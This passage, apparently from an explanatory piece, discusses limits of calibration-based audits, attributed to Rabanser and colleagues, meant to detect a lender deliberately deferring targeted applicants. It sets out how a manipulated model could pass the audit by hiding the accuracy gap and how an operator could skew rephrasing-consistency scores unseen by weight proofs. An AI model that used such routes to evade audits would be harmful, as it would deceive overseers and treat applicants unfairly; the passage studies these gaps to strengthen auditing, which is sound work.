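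Distribution shift can also make the audit's results misleading in both directions. A model that has not been manipulated may fail because the reference cases differ from its training data, so Rabanser and colleagues treat a failed audit as a reason to investigate, not as proof of manipulation. A manipulated model may pass if it is overconfident about other applicants. For example, if that bin has two other applicants for each targeted one, and the model is right about only 43% of those others, the bin's overall accuracy is exactly 60% and the gap disappears.

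Checking calibration separately for different groups would prevent this cancellation, but the auditor would have to guess which groups to check. Rabanser and colleagues recommend testing on data from several periods and populations. Even a well-calibrated model can defer one group more often because it has less information about them. Calibration also doesn't measure how fairly the lender treats people after deferring their applications.

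The audit would need further changes for a system that uses rephrasing consistency. Agreement isn't a calibrated probability, so a low score on accurate answers could occur without manipulation. An operator could also lower agreement for certain customers without changing the model, by choosing more disruptive rewordings or a stricter rule for matching answers. Checking a proof about the model's weights would not reveal this, so the audit would have to cover how the system writes the rewordings and compares the answers.
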